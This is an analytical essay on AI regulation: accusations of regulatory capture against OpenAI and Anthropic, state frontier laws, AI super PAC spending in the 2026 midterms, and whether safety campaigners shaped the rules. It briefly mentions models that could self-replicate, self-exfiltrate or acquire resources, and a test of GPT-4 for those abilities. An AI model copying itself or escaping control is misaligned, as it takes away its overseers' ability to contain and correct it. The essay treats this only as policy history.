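On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency to license and audit powerful models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that he wanted it to block any model that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". Senators from both parties were eager for his advice. In the transcript published in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), one senator asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules himself, and he replied that he loved his current job.

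Some critics thought Altman wanted regulation that would make it harder for newer companies to compete with OpenAI, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compared a licence to train models to a licence to write code. Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert, argued instead that asking for a new agency would give Altman time to pretend that no existing rules applied to his company.

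That July, Microsoft, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, to help craft new rules (Confino (2023)). Yann LeCun called it "incredibly arrogant" of leading companies to suggest that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely (The Decoder, *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*). In late October he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture (Futurism). Andrew Ng made a similar accusation that month, telling the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models (OODA Loop).

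Two years later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark of Anthropic found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

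The accusers had interests too. Meta gave its models away, and Ng invested in start-ups, as did Sacks before he joined the government. Those interests don't make them wrong, but neither side's motives can settle the question, and the content of the rules is better evidence.

### What capture would look like

A rule protects large companies if obeying it costs about the same whatever a company's size. Suppose an audit and the paperwork for it cost $2 million a year. Then

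burden = cost of compliance ÷ annual revenue

A $2 million burden is 0.02% for a company with $10 billion in revenue but 20% for a start-up with $10 million, which may be enough to keep the start-up out of the market. The signs of the kind of capture Ng described should therefore be a rule that weighs more heavily on newcomers and lobbying for it by established companies.

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't show the first sign. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the burden in the example could not exceed 0.4%, and the start-up would pay nothing. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has some lighter duties, but if it can afford the training run, it can afford to publish a report about it. SB 1047 had no revenue test, but it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

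Companies' positions on these laws fit the theory only in part:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed | Did not endorse; wanted federal or European compliance to count | Criticised |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Criticised an early version; supported the law when the governor signed it | Supported the law when the governor signed it | Opposed |
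| Federal preemption, 2025 | Opposed the ten-year ban on state laws | Asked for relief from state laws | Supported |

OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 but opposed a much milder bill the next year. In May 2025 Altman told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune (2025)). A company trying to shut out competitors with strict rules would hardly have behaved this way. Renieris's theory fits OpenAI's conduct better than Ng's, since the company welcomed a distant agency but resisted bills that were under consideration. But Altman may also have changed his mind, or decided that the politics had changed.

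Anthropic fits the theory better, because it did campaign for rules on its own industry. But Sacks overstated its influence. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, while Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken it. Most state AI bills concern matters such as deepfakes, hiring and children's chatbots. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only three weeks before Newsom signed it. Clark criticised an early version of the RAISE Act partly because its fines could hurt small companies. Amodei published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei's best point was that SB 53 exempts the start-ups Anthropic was accused of trying to crush.

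Ng had expected open-source developers to suffer most. Biden's order directed officials to study the risks of openly available models, and one reader of Barnett's post thought the government might ban or seriously restrict such models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring them but not restricting them. The forecast that fear of extinction would produce rules protecting the leading companies has **failed** in the United States, judging by the laws passed by December 2026.

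The question is **open** for the rules those companies now want. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the plans for outside testing of frontier models that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published in the summer of 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the regulator that certifies aircraft. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body overseen by the government, like the one for American stockbrokers. Altman proposed an international forum that would certify companies and countries. All three wanted the United States to set the terms and avoid a patchwork of state rules.

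Critics told Axios that such a system could entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification. This objection is much stronger here than against SB 53, because waiting for approval could ruin a start-up that would easily survive having to publish a document. Whether the system would entrench large companies depends on the exemptions and on who appoints and pays the testers. All three plans target a small class of very powerful models, so they would spare most newcomers but not a start-up that had caught up with the leaders.

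### Capture that prevents rules

Industry can also capture policy by stopping or weakening regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what capture would look like in AI for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting, which means deciding what policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Altman's hearing is a plausible example, since senators spent much of it asking him how to regulate his own company.

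There is more evidence for this kind of capture. *Time* reported that in 2022, eight months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The veto of SB 1047 and the weakening of SB 53 followed industry opposition.

The accusation of capture was useful to people who wanted no rules. In September 2023 the investor Elad Gil, who thought AI could threaten humanity's existence within decades, argued that regulating it now would push development overseas and favour large companies (Fortune (2023)). A legislator worried about capture can address the second point by exempting small companies from the law, whereas abandoning the law would suit large companies at least as well as passing it.

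But the industry failed to get Congress to block state AI laws in 2025, and Illinois added audit requirements the next year. The forecast that industry would prevent or weaken rules has **partly held**.

### The money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence which legislators were elected, mostly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

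The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sataua found that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The network wanted light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network also aimed to punish lawmakers who promoted state rules.

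Public First, a rival network, wanted stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on the condition that none of the money went to elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The two networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. The table lists some of the main contests, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). A dash means neither source mentions spending by that side.

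| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1m against Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Graham, with a group favouring data centres | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $0.59m for Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | $0.26m for Moskowitz | $0.86m for Singer | Moskowitz won |
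| Colorado 8th | – | $0.6m against Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $0.96m for Marques, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the race and lost, so the side asking for stricter rules did not always have less money.

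After that primary the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White explains that a network might prefer safe seats because backing a near-certain winner is a cheap way to earn loyalty and improves the network's success rate. A high share of winning candidates is therefore poor evidence of influence. Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by 30 October. The Republicans then lost both chambers.

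Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election results support him, but they don't show what voters thought of safety rules. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the backlash to data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The nickname Graham's opponent gave her, "Data Center Darline", also referred to data centres rather than loss of control of AI.

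### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can change the event it describes. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists repeated the prediction, workers organised, and their unions slowed or prevented the decline.

Warnings about AI could work the same way. Let *c* be the chance that people campaign against neglect. Then

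P(neglect) = *c* × P(neglect if they campaign) + (1 − *c*) × P(neglect if they don't)

Suppose a forecaster thinks governments have a 90% chance of neglecting AI risk if nobody campaigns and a 40% chance if people do, and she thinks a campaign is only 10% likely. Her overall forecast of neglect is 85% (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9). If her warning then inspires a campaign, the chance of neglect is 40% by her own estimates. Government action after that neither refutes her forecast nor confirms her 90% estimate, because nobody saw what would have happened without the campaign.

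This defence is easy to abuse, because a forecaster who claims success when governments do nothing and credit when they act can never be wrong. She has to state beforehand the condition under which her prediction would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares did so in 2025, when they wrote that a minor disaster might lead to a ban if officials had prepared. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, which ruled out any fire alarm, had no such condition. The stories Barnett criticised usually made an exception for a dramatic technical feat by a few researchers who took safety seriously, and seldom for a successful lobbying campaign, so someone who predicted neglect on those terms can't excuse the miss by pointing to lobbyists.

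### Who deserves the credit for 2023

Barnett credited language models with prompting the response of 2023 because it came so soon after they had impressed the public. Critics under his post replied that the measures "did not 'just happen'", and one thought most of that year's successes would not have occurred without people worried about AI. Barnett wanted campaigners to move to problems that governments would not solve by default, while his critics wanted them to do more of what seemed to be working.

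The reader who cited China's early rules as a test of this question also pointed to the EU's AI Act, and Barnett agreed that both supported his view. But the reader thought that without these campaigners, Biden's order would have looked more like the White House's October 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document on issues such as discrimination and privacy.

Sorting the rules by date and by the campaigners' influence makes the comparison clearer:

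| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Little influence from people worried about catastrophe | China's rules on algorithms; the EU's first draft; the US *Blueprint*. None concentrates on catastrophe | China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Mostly about political content |
| Considerable influence | No clear case | Biden's order; the EU's rules for systemic risk; SB 1047. Computing thresholds and tests for dangerous abilities |

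Governments regulated AI in every column that contains a case, so regulation in general did not depend on these campaigners. Rules about catastrophe appear only where capable language models and influential campaigners were both present. Campaigners had warned about AI for about twenty years before ChatGPT without getting a binding rule on it, which suggests that warnings alone were not enough to produce one.

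The origins of some of the provisions can be traced. In July 2023 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, suggested defining frontier models by training computation and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. Biden's order used the same number that October. *Politico* later reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk.

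The warnings also led to tests for dangerous abilities. In early 2023 a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI described the test when it released the model, and two months later Altman asked senators to block models with those abilities.

These connections show where the wording came from, but officials might have written similar rules without them. The same reader thought that testing a model by trying to make it misbehave was common sense, and doubted that China had learned it from Western safety researchers. The table also has an empty cell and only a few cases, from countries that differ in many other ways. For example, China's government cares more about political speech than most governments do, regardless of who lobbies it.

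The warnings may have reached even the Trump administration, which was hostile to the safety movement, through Anthropic. The administration's response in 2026 is therefore a less clean test of how governments act without such warnings than it first appeared. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a pessimistic essay from inside the movement, complains that some officials regarded the whole subject as a regulatory capture scheme by Anthropic. Yet those officials restricted frontier models within months of learning what Mythos could do, as Barnett would have expected. They learned it because Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about catastrophe, held the model back and explained why.

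The claim that warnings of government neglect proved wrong because they prompted governments to act has **partly held**. Campaigners very probably shaped the rules' provisions on catastrophe. Whether they also made governments act sooner is **open**, because we can't observe what governments would have done from 2023 without them.

### Warnings that started companies

The warnings also helped create the leading AI companies. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who became concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round.

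The warnings' influence is even clearer in OpenAI's origins. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Three months later he told Elon Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from building AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. Staff who thought OpenAI was not careful enough left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

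Altman's claim is probably too strong, and he had reasons to enjoy making it. Google had its own large AI laboratory by 2011, and its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, so someone would have built powerful chatbots eventually. But OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and Google hurried to respond, so fear of a careless developer plausibly made the race start earlier.

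The founders would reply that AI was coming anyway and that it is better for worried people to build it. Other companies copied Anthropic's safety framework, which supports that view, though Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment weakens it. The company has also hired many people who might otherwise criticise it. *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and warns that this is dangerous if profit or status distorts the company's judgement. One commenter called the estimate an exaggeration because many safety organisations are independent, and another thought it plausible for technical work but false for policy.

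This history makes the dispute over credit harder to settle, because the best-known language model came from a company founded partly out of fear of AI. Advocacy therefore influenced governments both directly, through people who drafted rules, and indirectly, through a product that frightened the public. That product also made the danger arrive sooner. Nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner, so it is unclear whether the warnings made catastrophe less likely overall.
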